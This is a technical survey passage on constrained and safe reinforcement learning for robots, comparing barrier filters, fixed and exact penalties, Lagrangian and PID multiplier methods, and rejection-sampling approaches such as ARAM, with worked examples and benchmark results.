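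Yang and colleagues tested which parts of training make a policy safe without its filter. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some policies trained with a barrier filter on, some with an added reward term, some with both and some with neither. The reward term penalises a proposed action for breaking the barrier condition and for differing from the filter's correction. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

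| Training | Filter on in testing | Filter off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did well with the filter on, but with it off did worse than a policy trained with no protection. Training did not discourage unsafe proposals, because the filter corrected them without a penalty. Without the filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term scored 92.7%, against 91.9% for the reward term alone. This gap is within sampling error, so the reward term explains nearly all of the safety that remained without the filter. The filter did prevent collisions during training and speed up learning. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, training with both had a clearer advantage over the reward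 term alone, 91.7% against 87.6%.

The reward term is less effective when several robots share a space. Gadipudi and colleagues found that policies trained with the CBF-RL method collided in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in up to 67% with three robots and four obstacles. SAC trained with only the filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was off. They give two reasons for such failures. The critic assigns the outcome of the corrected action to the unsafe action the policy proposed, and the filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy never learns to recover from them.

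Their method addresses both problems. It learns values only from executed actions and never uses the critic to rate an untried proposal. It also generates artificial near-collision states, computes the filter's output in each, and trains the policy to imitate it. When robots sensed only their surroundings, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

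How safe a policy is without its filter also depends on how close the task keeps it to the limit. Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC through a filter with a penalty on corrections, then switched the filter off. At most 2.1% of episodes were unsafe on each quadrotor task, but 15% and 30% were unsafe on the two pole-balancing tasks and at least 80% on each of the two running tasks. With the filter on, the quadrotors were close to a barrier limit on at most 3% of steps, compared with 69% and 99% for the running robots. The running tasks reward speed, so the robot stays near its speed limit, where even a small error is a violation.

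For robots that control their speed directly, Gadipudi and colleagues bound how far such errors can carry the system. When α(h) is a constant α times h, a policy that starts in the safe set and breaks the barrier condition by at most ν at every step never lets h fall below −ν/α. For the cart, exceeding the speed limit by up to 0.1 would take it at most 0.05 past the barrier, so an engineer could place the barrier 0.05 before the wall. But the bound holds only if the error stays within ν in every state the policy visits, and training can measure the error only in the states it samples.

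## When does a penalty produce a feasible policy?

A penalty needs only a cost signal after the action, whereas a barrier filter needs a model of the dynamics, and masking and projection require knowing which actions are feasible. But a penalty doesn't block any actions, so whether the trained policy stays within the limit depends on the penalty's weight and the kind of limit.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy π should

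maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R and J_C are the expected total reward and cost, and d is the budget. A fixed penalty changes the problem to

maximise J_R(π) − w · J_C(π)

where the designer chooses the weight w before training. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − w · c, so any standard algorithm can work on it. But the budget d no longer appears in it.

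### A risky option and a safe one

Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky option with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe option with reward 0 and cost 0. The budget for expected cost is 0.3. If the agent takes the risky option with probability p, its expected reward and cost are both p, so the best feasible policy sets p = 0.3.

The penalised objective is (1 − w) · p, a straight line in p. With a weight of 0.9 the line slopes upwards, so the best policy always takes the risk and uses more than three times the budget, while with a weight of 1.1 it slopes downwards and the best policy never takes the risk. At a weight of exactly 1, every value of p scores 0, so training need not settle on 0.3.

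An entropy bonus makes the best policy unique. If the designer adds 0.1 times the entropy of the choice, a penalty weight of 1.085 gives 30%. But a weight of 1 gives 50% and a weight of 1.2 gives 12%, so the designer still has to find the right weight.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Lagrangian methods let the program search for the weight. They use the objective

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

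and alternate between two steps:

1. Train the policy with the reward r − λ · c.
2. Measure the policy's cost, and replace λ with λ + η · (J_C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative.

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and η is its step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the policy exceeds the constraint limit and falls when it is under the limit.

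In the two-option example, suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.6, and in every round the program finds the best policy for the current λ. A round with the risky option then raises λ by 0.42, and a round with the safe option lowers it by 0.18.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
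| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From round 3 onwards, the values repeat every ten rounds. Three of those ten rounds use the risky option, so the average cost is exactly 0.3, but no round has a policy with p = 0.3.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy changes gradually, so p oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. While λ is below 1, p rises. By the time λ reaches 1, p is at its peak and far over budget, so λ keeps rising until p has fallen back to 0.3. λ is then at its peak, and it pushes p well below the budget. The same process then runs in reverse. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillations or overshoot in most of the tasks they tried, with the cost and the multiplier a quarter of a cycle apart.

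### PID control, trust regions and log barriers

The plain update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional and a derivative term to make a *PID controller*:

λ = K_P · (J_C − d) + K_I · (sum of past violations) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)

with negative results again replaced by 0. The proportional term does most of the damping. Suppose the integral part has settled at 1 and K_P is 2. A policy with p = 0.4 then faces a λ of 1.2, which pushes p down, and a policy with p = 0.2 faces a λ of 0.8, which pushes it up. The line that was flat at λ = 1 now slopes towards 0.3 from both sides. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing, before the policy exceeds the budget.

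Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The proportional term reduced the total violation over training in all four tasks they report, for a wide range of K_I. A large K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes from one update to the next, and the return fell.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over its cost budget, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The method divides the violation by the squared length of the cost's gradient, which makes the correction strong where the cost barely changes with the policy's parameters and weak where a large one would overshoot.

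At each update, trust-region methods such as *constrained policy optimization* (CPO) look for the best policy close to the current one whose predicted cost is within the budget. They don't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. If p starts at 0.1 and may change by 0.05 per update, it moves to 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and stops there. Because the prediction is approximate, CPO guarantees only that the policy nearly satisfies the budget. It also takes more computation, because each update requires second-order information and a line search.

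A log barrier adds (1/t) · log(d − J_C) to the reward objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. In the two-option example the best p is 0.3 − 1/t, which is 0.2 for t = 10 and 0.29 for t = 100, so the policy always leaves part of the budget unused. The logarithm is undefined if the policy is over budget, and Stooke and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised policy may well be.

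### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove a result about the *duality gap* that seems to settle the matter in favour of multipliers. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, because the term −λ · (J_C − d) is zero or positive for a feasible policy. The lowest value of D is therefore the tightest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best feasible reward.

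In the two-option example, D(λ) is 1 − 0.7λ up to λ = 1 and 0.3λ beyond it. Its lowest value is 0.3, which equals the best feasible reward, so the gap is zero.

By the theorem, the gap is zero in every constrained Markov decision process with bounded rewards and costs, provided some policy's cost is strictly below the budget. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Total reward and total cost are linear in these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy with those averaged frequencies. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and every point on its curve has a matching multiplier.

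For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the duality gap by a multiple of the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. The gap can also be nonzero when the policy has to allow for the worst case among several possible dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example of this.

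Even when the duality gap is zero, solving the dual problem gives only the best reward and the right multiplier. In the example that multiplier is 1, and every policy then maximises L, including the one that always takes the risk.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such ties are common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one often requires randomising. When it does, the right multiplier always leaves the policy that solves the problem tied with others that don't.

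In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. They trained it with multiplier updates for 400,000 short episodes, and the policy kept switching between extremes. After one multiplier crossed the critical value, the policy took about 8,000 episodes to respond. The agent's time in each room met the requirement on average over the run, but an engineer who stopped training at an arbitrary point would have kept a policy that violated it.

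Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a policy that takes λ as an input, so that the program can keep updating λ after deployment. Alternatively, the engineer can save the policies from training and pick one at random for each run. With the ten policies from the cycle above, the agent would take the risk in 30% of runs. Averaging the saved networks' weights instead would rarely produce a policy that behaves like this mixture.

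### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty on the total cost is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, and the core of their case is that the penalised problem may not have the right solution for any weight. They illustrate this with a problem that has one variable x between 0 and π/2:

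minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5

Suppose we minimise cos x over 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2, with sin x limited to at most 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, or about 0.52. The penalised objective, cos x + c · sin x, is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint and no value of c gives the constrained solution. With c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. With c above 1, it is at 0, where the limit is met but cos x is higher than it needs to be.

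This is worse than the two-option example, where the right policy is at least tied for optimal when the weight is 1. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues rules out such cases when the policy can be any rule, including a random one. They can still arise when the network restricts the possible policies, as most networks in use do by outputting only the mean of a distribution and perhaps its variance.

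Plain multiplier updates also fail on the cosine problem. Ramirez and colleagues needed a proportional term with enough damping to solve it. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* likewise attributes the instability of multiplier methods to the non-convex shape of the Lagrangian.

Another objection to penalties is that their weights are hard to tune. A budget has the same units as the quantity it limits, but the right weight depends on the scale of the reward. If the risky option's reward rises from 1 to 2, the critical weight doubles, while the budget of 0.3 stays the same. Testing each weight also takes a full training run.

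Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The average was 54% or lower with 14 of them and 75% or higher with the other six. When they used a multiplier instead, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid hit the 70% target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight, and each run took about 5% longer. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight.

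They also object that penalties make accountability harder. Raising a budget from 0.3 to 0.4 openly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes it in a way that looks like routine tuning. With a penalty, there is also no stated limit to check the result against.

The main defence of fixed penalties is that they are simple. They need no extra variables or controllers, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable compromise. Ramirez and colleagues accept this defence for preferences that have no clear threshold, such as smoother movements. They also grant that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a policy may meet a requirement on the training data but break it on new data. They point out that penalised training doesn't solve this second problem either.

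### Penalties that are exact

A different kind of penalty escapes much of this criticism by charging only for the excess over the budget:

J_R − κ · max(0, J_C − d)

In the two-option example with κ = 5, this objective rises with slope 1 until p reaches 0.3 and then falls with slope −4, so the best policy takes the risk 30% of the time. A penalty is called *exact* if its best policy also solves the constrained problem. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this penalty is exact for convex problems whenever κ exceeds the optimal multiplier, which is 1 in this example. The designer therefore needs only a large enough κ, not a precise one. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds a version of PPO on this idea.

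If the penalty were instead (κ/2) times the squared excess, no finite κ would produce a feasible policy, because the best p would be 0.3 + 1/κ, which exceeds the budget of 0.3.

The exact penalty can be hard to train with. Its slope changes abruptly at the budget, where the best policy often lies, so fixed-size updates oscillate across the budget. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) smooths the change in slope for this reason. The program also has to estimate J_C from sampled episodes, and near the budget a small error can turn the penalty on or off.

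Even a fixed penalty can give exactly the right policy when the policy must never fail. If the budget in the two-option example is 0, every weight above 1 gives the right policy. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for deterministic systems in which failure ends the task. In these systems, some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes every optimal controller avoid failure whenever possible and collect as much reward as any safe controller can.

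The penalty has to outweigh any reward the agent could collect before failing, and discounting can make the required penalty very large. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 now but makes a crash unavoidable, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. The penalty must exceed 2.9 if the crash comes after 10 steps, and 194 if it comes after 50.

Massiani and colleagues write that designers often can't compute the minimum penalty. Choosing a very large one to be safe can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, as with the penalised game agents that learned little beyond avoiding invalid commands. The theorem also describes the optimal controller, which a network may approach only after many failures or not at all.

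### How often Lagrangian methods break the budget

The largest recent comparison is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, four on navigating around hazards and four on running under a speed limit. They first used 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10 to map the trade-off between return and cost. They then set two cost limits per task and compared the best fixed weight for each limit with plain multiplier updates and with a PID controller. Each condition had ten seeds and 35 million steps, for a total of 2,480 runs.

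The table gives the average return over the last 5% of training for some of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed weight | Plain multiplier | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Walker2D, 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
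| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost met the limit in 12 with the plain multiplier and in 9 with each of the other two methods. Some of the remaining averages exceeded the limit only slightly. The fixed weights often produced costs far above or below the limit, although Spoor and colleagues had chosen them from an extensive search.

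No method was best throughout, and the ranking changed with the limit even within a task. The PID controller had only one setting, with very small gains and no derivative term, so its results are weak evidence of what a well-tuned controller could do. Costs also varied so much between seeds that a method could meet the limit on average while individual runs broke it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

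These figures describe the end of training, and violations are far more common before that. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of training in which the cost exceeded its limit. When PPO was trained to drive a simulated race car to a goal, the share was 81% with a plain multiplier, 72% with PID control and 47% with their own controller. Their controller estimates how other influences, such as the policy's own learning, are moving the cost, and corrects for them. It also starts with a looser budget and tightens it gradually, which avoids a large early jump in λ. The advantage was much smaller with the off-policy algorithm TD3, where the shares on the same task were 75%, 73% and 71%.

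Trust-region methods such as CPO don't clearly do better than Lagrangian methods. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO and related methods kept returns close to those of unconstrained training but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints. On robot arms, however, Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task.

A policy with an acceptable average cost can also have some episodes with very high costs. In a driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a PID-controlled policy had an average cost of 13.7 during training, but a tenth of its episodes had costs of at least 48 and one in a hundred had costs of at least 83. CPO had an average cost of 16.8, with a tenth of episodes at 53 or more and one in a hundred at 73 or more.

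### Limits that nobody can write down in advance

Despite these violations, penalties can handle some constraints that the other mechanisms can't, because nobody has to know beforehand which actions are infeasible. In Safety Gym, a four-legged robot with 12 joints incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, which it senses only coarsely. No simple rule identifies which joint torques will lead to a collision two seconds later. The critic can learn this from experience, because it estimates future costs the same way it estimates future rewards, but the robot has to hit some hazards first.

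Penalties can also shape behaviour over a whole episode. Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal across one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. No single step towards that bridge is forbidden, so a mask based only on the agent's position can't express the limit. A high expected penalty at the bridge lowered the value of the steps leading there, so the agent learned to take the longer route from the start. Penalties can handle limits on total wear or energy use in the same way.

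A designer can sometimes turn a limit on total cost into a limit that applies at every step. *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward once the agent has used it up. In the driving task, this cut the average cost to 0.2, and at least 99% of episodes had no cost. The return was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the PID-controlled policy.

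## Why does rejection sampling fail when few actions are feasible, and what can replace it?

Resampling, which statisticians call rejection sampling, reproduces the truncated policy exactly and takes 1/Z draws on average. If Z is 0.01, the average is 100 draws, but one action in a hundred takes about 460 or more. A robot that needs a new command every few milliseconds can't wait that long, so the program has to stop after a fixed number of attempts.

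### What a cap on attempts changes

If the program allows C attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − Z)^C, and the program must then execute a fallback action. For the cart, where Z is 0.136, all ten of ten attempts fail in 23% of trials. If the fallback is a force of 1.5, the cart applies exactly that force in those trials, regardless of how likely it is under the policy.

The cap also changes the gradient. The sampler accepts a feasible action a with probability

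[π(a | s) / Z] · [1 − (1 − Z)^C]

Without a cap, the second factor is 1 and the result is the truncated policy. With a cap of one, the second factor is Z, which cancels and leaves π(a | s), as in replacement. With a larger finite cap, the correct score subtracts only part of ∇ log Z, about half for the cart with a cap of ten.

A large enough cap makes these errors negligible. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) shows that if an algorithm needs N samples, capping each at C draws adds at most N(1 − Z)^C to its probability of failure. For a million samples with Z at 0.01, a cap of 1,840 draws keeps the added probability below 1%.

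An engineer can also keep Z from becoming too small. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), a policy picks a category of output, and an existing system generates candidates until one falls in that category. The policy may pick only categories that the system produces with at least some minimum probability, which limits the average number of draws. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, capping the number of draws changes the expected reward by at most twice the probability that all draws fail. With a minimum probability of 5% and a cap of 100 draws, that change is at most 0.012.

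If the cap on attempts is too low for the acceptance rate, the sampler may often need a fallback. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) applies capped resampling to language-model reasoning, with a verifier's score setting the probability of accepting each candidate. Accepted candidates follow the intended distribution exactly, but all attempts failed in about 46% of decoding steps, and in up to 71% under much stronger guidance. When all attempts fail, the method picks one of the rejected candidates, favoring those with better scores. This fallback can't be used with a hard constraint, because every rejected candidate is infeasible.

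For convex sets, Stolz and colleagues switch to hit-and-run, a random walk inside the feasible set, after 100 failed attempts, which avoids a biased fallback. On thousands of random polytopes with two to six dimensions, plain rejection was occasionally very slow, and the switch removed those delays. Hit-and-run alone had a much higher median time. For general non-convex sets, they recommend capping the number of attempts, then using a feasible fallback action and accepting the bias.

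### How quickly Z shrinks

Suppose a robot has n joints with torques between −1 and 1, and its battery limits the sum of the squared torques to 1. The feasible set is then a ball of radius 1 inside a cube of side 2. An untrained policy that draws evenly from the cube has the following Z:

| Joints | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 79% | 52% | 8% | 0.25% | 0.0000025% |
| Average draws | 1.3 | 1.9 | 12 | 400 | 41 million |

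The square of a random torque averages 1/3, so the sum of squares averages 2 with six joints and 6.7 with 20, far above the limit. At a million tests per second, finding a feasible action for the 20-joint robot would take 41 seconds on average. Rejection sampling has the same problem with long texts. If each token has a 99% chance of keeping a text valid, only 0.7% of 500-token texts are valid.

Z also depends on how widely the policy spreads its draws. If the 20 torques have independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, Z is 0.005%. It rises to 6% at a standard deviation of 0.3 and to 80% at 0.2. A trained policy can therefore have a high acceptance rate even if the feasible set is a tiny part of the cube.

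An equality constraint makes Z 0 for any policy with a continuous density. If three shares must add up to 1, three independent draws almost never do. *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* (2018) describes the same problem for robot planners, which often can't find solutions that lie in a set of zero volume. A tolerance makes Z positive, but Z can still be small. In one bike-sharing task, three stations with room for 40 bikes each must receive a total of 90, give or take 5. If the program draws each number uniformly between 0 and 40, 7% of draws pass. With a tolerance of 0.5, only 0.7% would. For a simple sum, drawing all the numbers but one and calculating the last works better.

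### Poor coverage and discarded information

When Z is low, the policy may cover the feasible set poorly, even if sampling is fast. For example, when the cart's feasible interval is [3, 4], the forces crowd near 3 because the interval lies in the tail of the bell curve. The interval [0, 0.01] also has a low Z, 0.004, but the policy covers it almost evenly.

Plain resampling also discards useful information. Suppose the program adds up the scores of all draws in a step, including the rejected ones. With the cart's original interval, [1, 2], an accepted force follows 6.36 rejected draws on average, each with an average score of −0.217, for a total of −1.38. If the accepted force is 1.4, the sum averages 0.02, which is exactly the score under the truncated policy. In general,

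(1/Z − 1) · E[ ∇ log π(a | s) | a infeasible ] = −∇ log Z

The rejected draws therefore supply the log Z term without an integral, but the estimate is noisy. For the cart, the summed score has a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 0.27 for the exact score.

### ARAM: treating rejected draws as experience

Hung and colleagues use the rejected draws in a different way. Their method, ARAM, combines resampling with a modified decision process in which every draw counts as a step:

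- A feasible action works as usual. It earns its reward, and the system moves to the next state.
- An infeasible action earns no reward, incurs a fixed penalty K and leaves the state unchanged. This is called a *self-loop*.

The self-loop matches resampling, in which the system stays in its current state until the program finds a feasible action. The learning algorithm needs only the log-probability of each draw under the original policy, so it doesn't have to compute Z. As the critic learns to assign low values to infeasible actions, the policy shifts probability towards feasible ones and the acceptance rate rises.

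The objective gives the reward a weight λ_r and the penalty a weight λ_c, with λ_r + λ_c = 1. If λ_c is too small, the acceptance rate stays low, and if λ_c is too large, the policy becomes overcautious. ARAM draws the weights at random during training instead of tuning them, and supplies them as inputs to the policy and the critic, which are based on SAC. This lets one policy learn many trade-offs, and the engineer chooses the weights after training. In their tests, Hung and colleagues set λ_r to 0.9 and λ_c to 0.1. On Half Cheetah and Ant, two simulated running robots, versions trained with a single fixed pair of weights did not achieve both high reward and a high acceptance rate.

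They prove that the best feasible policy in the original problem is also optimal in the modified one, whatever the weights. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an optimal deterministic policy chooses an infeasible action in some state. The state never changes, so the agent pays the penalty forever. The value is −λ_c K / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.
2. A feasible action in that state would earn a reward of at least 0. At worst, the agent would pay the penalty forever from the next step onwards, so the value is at least −γ λ_c K / (1 − γ).
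3. The second value is higher, so the original policy was not optimal.

The proof assumes that every state has a feasible action and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hung and colleagues point out that any bounded reward can be rescaled to that range. Without rescaling, the result can fail. Suppose every feasible step has a reward of −1, K is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Taking feasible actions forever has a value of −90, but endless rejection has a value of only −1, so training would push the policy away from the feasible set. In their experiments, returns are negative on the robot-arm reaching and bike-sharing tasks, so the theorem covers those tasks only after rescaling.

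Early in training, rejected draws can far outnumber executed actions. If Z is 4%, there are 24 rejections for each accepted action, and 96% of a single replay buffer would be self-loops. ARAM therefore stores executed and rejected actions in separate buffers. At first, it takes 20% of its training samples from the buffer of rejected actions, then reduces this share as training goes on.

In testing, Hung and colleagues use projection as a last resort for any infeasible actions that remain. This guarantees that the system executes only feasible actions, but it puts some probability back on the boundary of the feasible set.

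### How well ARAM worked

Hung and colleagues compared ARAM with the Frank-Wolfe method, FlowPG and two projection methods, using five seeds per task. They drew 100 actions from each trained policy at every step and counted how many were feasible, which estimates Z. HopperVel is a one-legged robot that must hold a target speed, and Network is a traffic-routing task. The projection column shows the better of the two projection methods on each task.

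| Task | Projection | Frank-Wolfe | FlowPG | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| HopperVel | 60% | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Reacher | 93% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 97% | 78% | 78% |
| Ant | 41% | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| Network | 4% | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Bikes, 3 stations | 28% | 73% | 59% | 72% |
| Bikes, 5 stations | 31% | 84% | 68% | 77% |

ARAM clearly trailed Frank-Wolfe on HopperVel and Half Cheetah. On Half Cheetah, ARAM's acceptance rate had a standard deviation of 29 points across seeds, so some runs learned the limit much better than others. The gap on the larger bike task was well within the spread between runs.

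ARAM's lower acceptance rates did not seem to reduce its returns, which Hung and colleagues report were consistently the best in the comparison. They also added a projection to FOCOPS, an algorithm for average-cost budgets, and compared it with ARAM. ARAM's average return was higher on all eight tasks, including 8,380 against 6,080 on Half Cheetah and 5,000 against 3,060 on Ant.

ARAM seldom needs a projection, so in most cases it solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than the other methods. The difference in running time was much smaller. On the four robot tasks with reported timings, ARAM took 45 to 64 seconds to run a million test steps, and the next fastest method took 1.3 to 3.2 times as long.

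Several of these feasible sets are only moderately small. If the torques are uniform between −1 and 1, 22% of Ant's actions and 4% of Reacher's are feasible. If bike numbers are drawn uniformly up to each station's capacity, the shares are 7% with three stations and 2.6% with five. An untrained policy would therefore need at most tens of draws per action on average. ARAM also did best on Hung and colleagues' network task with 20 traffic flows, but the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine Z.

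ARAM's penalty would help little if Z were one in a million. Until the policy draws a feasible action, every draw gets the same penalty and the same self-loop, so the critic cannot learn that any direction is better than another. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation would provide a direction. Stolz and colleagues also object that rejection sampling cannot guarantee how long computing an action will take, even if training usually keeps the acceptance rate high.

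### The other mechanisms as Z falls

The robot with the battery limit shows how differently the mechanisms respond. The table assumes an untrained policy that draws evenly from the cube.

| Mechanism | 6 joints (Z = 8%) | 20 joints (Z = 2.5 in 100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by hit-and-run | 216 steps of the walk per action | 8,000 steps per action |
| Resampling | 12 draws per action | 41 million draws per action |
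| Projection | 92% of actions on the surface of the ball | All but one in 41 million on the surface |
| Replacement | 8% of actions from the policy | One in 41 million from the policy |
| Penalty | About 81,000 feasible actions in the first million | Probably none in the first million |

Masking still works when few actions are feasible, as long as the program has an explicit description of the feasible set. With a finite list of actions, masking takes the same amount of computation whatever Z is. For this robot, resampling needs fewer draws than hit-and-run needs steps with up to 11 joints, and more with 12 or more. Because each hit-and-run step takes longer than testing a draw, hit-and-run becomes faster overall only at a somewhat higher number of joints.

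Projection also returns an action at any Z, but nearly always one on the boundary. For the 20-joint robot, 88% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius, so most feasible actions are close to the boundary anyway. Projection works well if the best action uses nearly all the available power, but if the best action uses very little, the executed actions are far from it, and the projection removes the part of the gradient that would move the policy inwards.

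Under a penalty, the 20-joint robot has only about a 2% chance of finding even one feasible action in its first million steps. If every violation has the same penalty, the policy has nothing to learn from until it finds one. A penalty proportional to the excess power lets the policy learn to reduce its torques before then, but the robot still executes every infeasible action it tries while it learns.

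### Better proposals

A sampler doesn't have to draw its candidates from the policy. It can draw them from any distribution q that covers the feasible set, provided it corrects for the difference. It accepts a feasible candidate a with probability

π(a | s) / (M · q(a))

where M is large enough to keep this ratio at or below 1. Take the cart with feasible interval [3, 4] again. The sampler can draw candidates evenly from the interval and always accept a force of 3, but accept a force of 4 only 3% of the time, because the bell curve is that much lower there. It then accepts 30% of candidates overall, so an action takes 3.4 draws on average instead of about 760. The accepted forces still follow the truncated curve, so this removes the delay but not the crowding near 3.

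Reducing the crowding requires changing the target distribution. Hung and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which gives more probability to extreme values. This improved performance slightly, especially early in training.

The best proposal distribution depends on the target. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) samples from a constrained policy that lies between a safe policy and a newly optimised one. When the constraint is strict, this target resembles the safe policy, so drawing candidates from the safe policy tends to be efficient. The optimised policy is the better source under a loose constraint, and the engineer can use a mixture of the two for cases in between.

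A network can also learn to generate feasible actions. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) trains such a network using a model of which actions are feasible, then trains the policy to choose among the generated actions. It reports clearly better training performance, especially when the feasibility model is imperfect. But if a generative model needs feasible examples for training and Z is tiny, collecting those examples by rejection sampling fails for the same reason as sampling actions that way. The CV-Flows method of Brahmanage and colleagues avoids this problem.

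### Tightening the limit in stages

A curriculum starts with a loose limit and tightens it as the policy improves. Suppose the cart's allowed interval starts at [1, 4], then narrows to [2, 4] and finally to [3, 4], and that in each stage the policy's mean moves to the average accepted force while its standard deviation stays at 1. The sampler then needs an average of 6.3, 3.2 and 3.8 draws per action at the start of the three stages. If training began with [3, 4], the sampler would need about 760 draws per action at the start.

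Algorithms for estimating volumes use the same idea. *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014) draws points from each of a series of nested sets, counts how many fall in the next smaller one, and combines the ratios. If each set had half the volume of the one before, 26 sets would be enough to get from the cube to the 20-joint robot's ball. *A Cubic Algorithm for Computing Gaussian Volume* (2013) instead uses a series of bell curves, where a random point from one is a good starting point for sampling from the next. The number of curves grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

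A curriculum for a policy raises three problems that volume estimation doesn't. The system executes actions that satisfy the loose limit but break the final one, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on hardware. The best actions under the loose limit may also be far from the best ones under the final limit, so the policy may have to unlearn some of its training. Finally, the engineer needs a way to loosen the constraint gradually, which is possible with a power limit but not with a test that only returns yes or no.

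### Random walks and separate regions

Markov chain samplers, such as hit-and-run, move from one feasible point to another instead of drawing each point independently. They need a feasible starting point, which can be hard to find when Z is small. *Sampling of Shape Expressions* (2021) reports that, in its experiments, versions of hit-and-run that had to search for their own starting point failed above 10 dimensions. With a further refinement, the method drew 100 points from a 100-dimensional ball in 12 seconds. A control invariant set can help because a known safe action, such as braking, can serve as the starting point.

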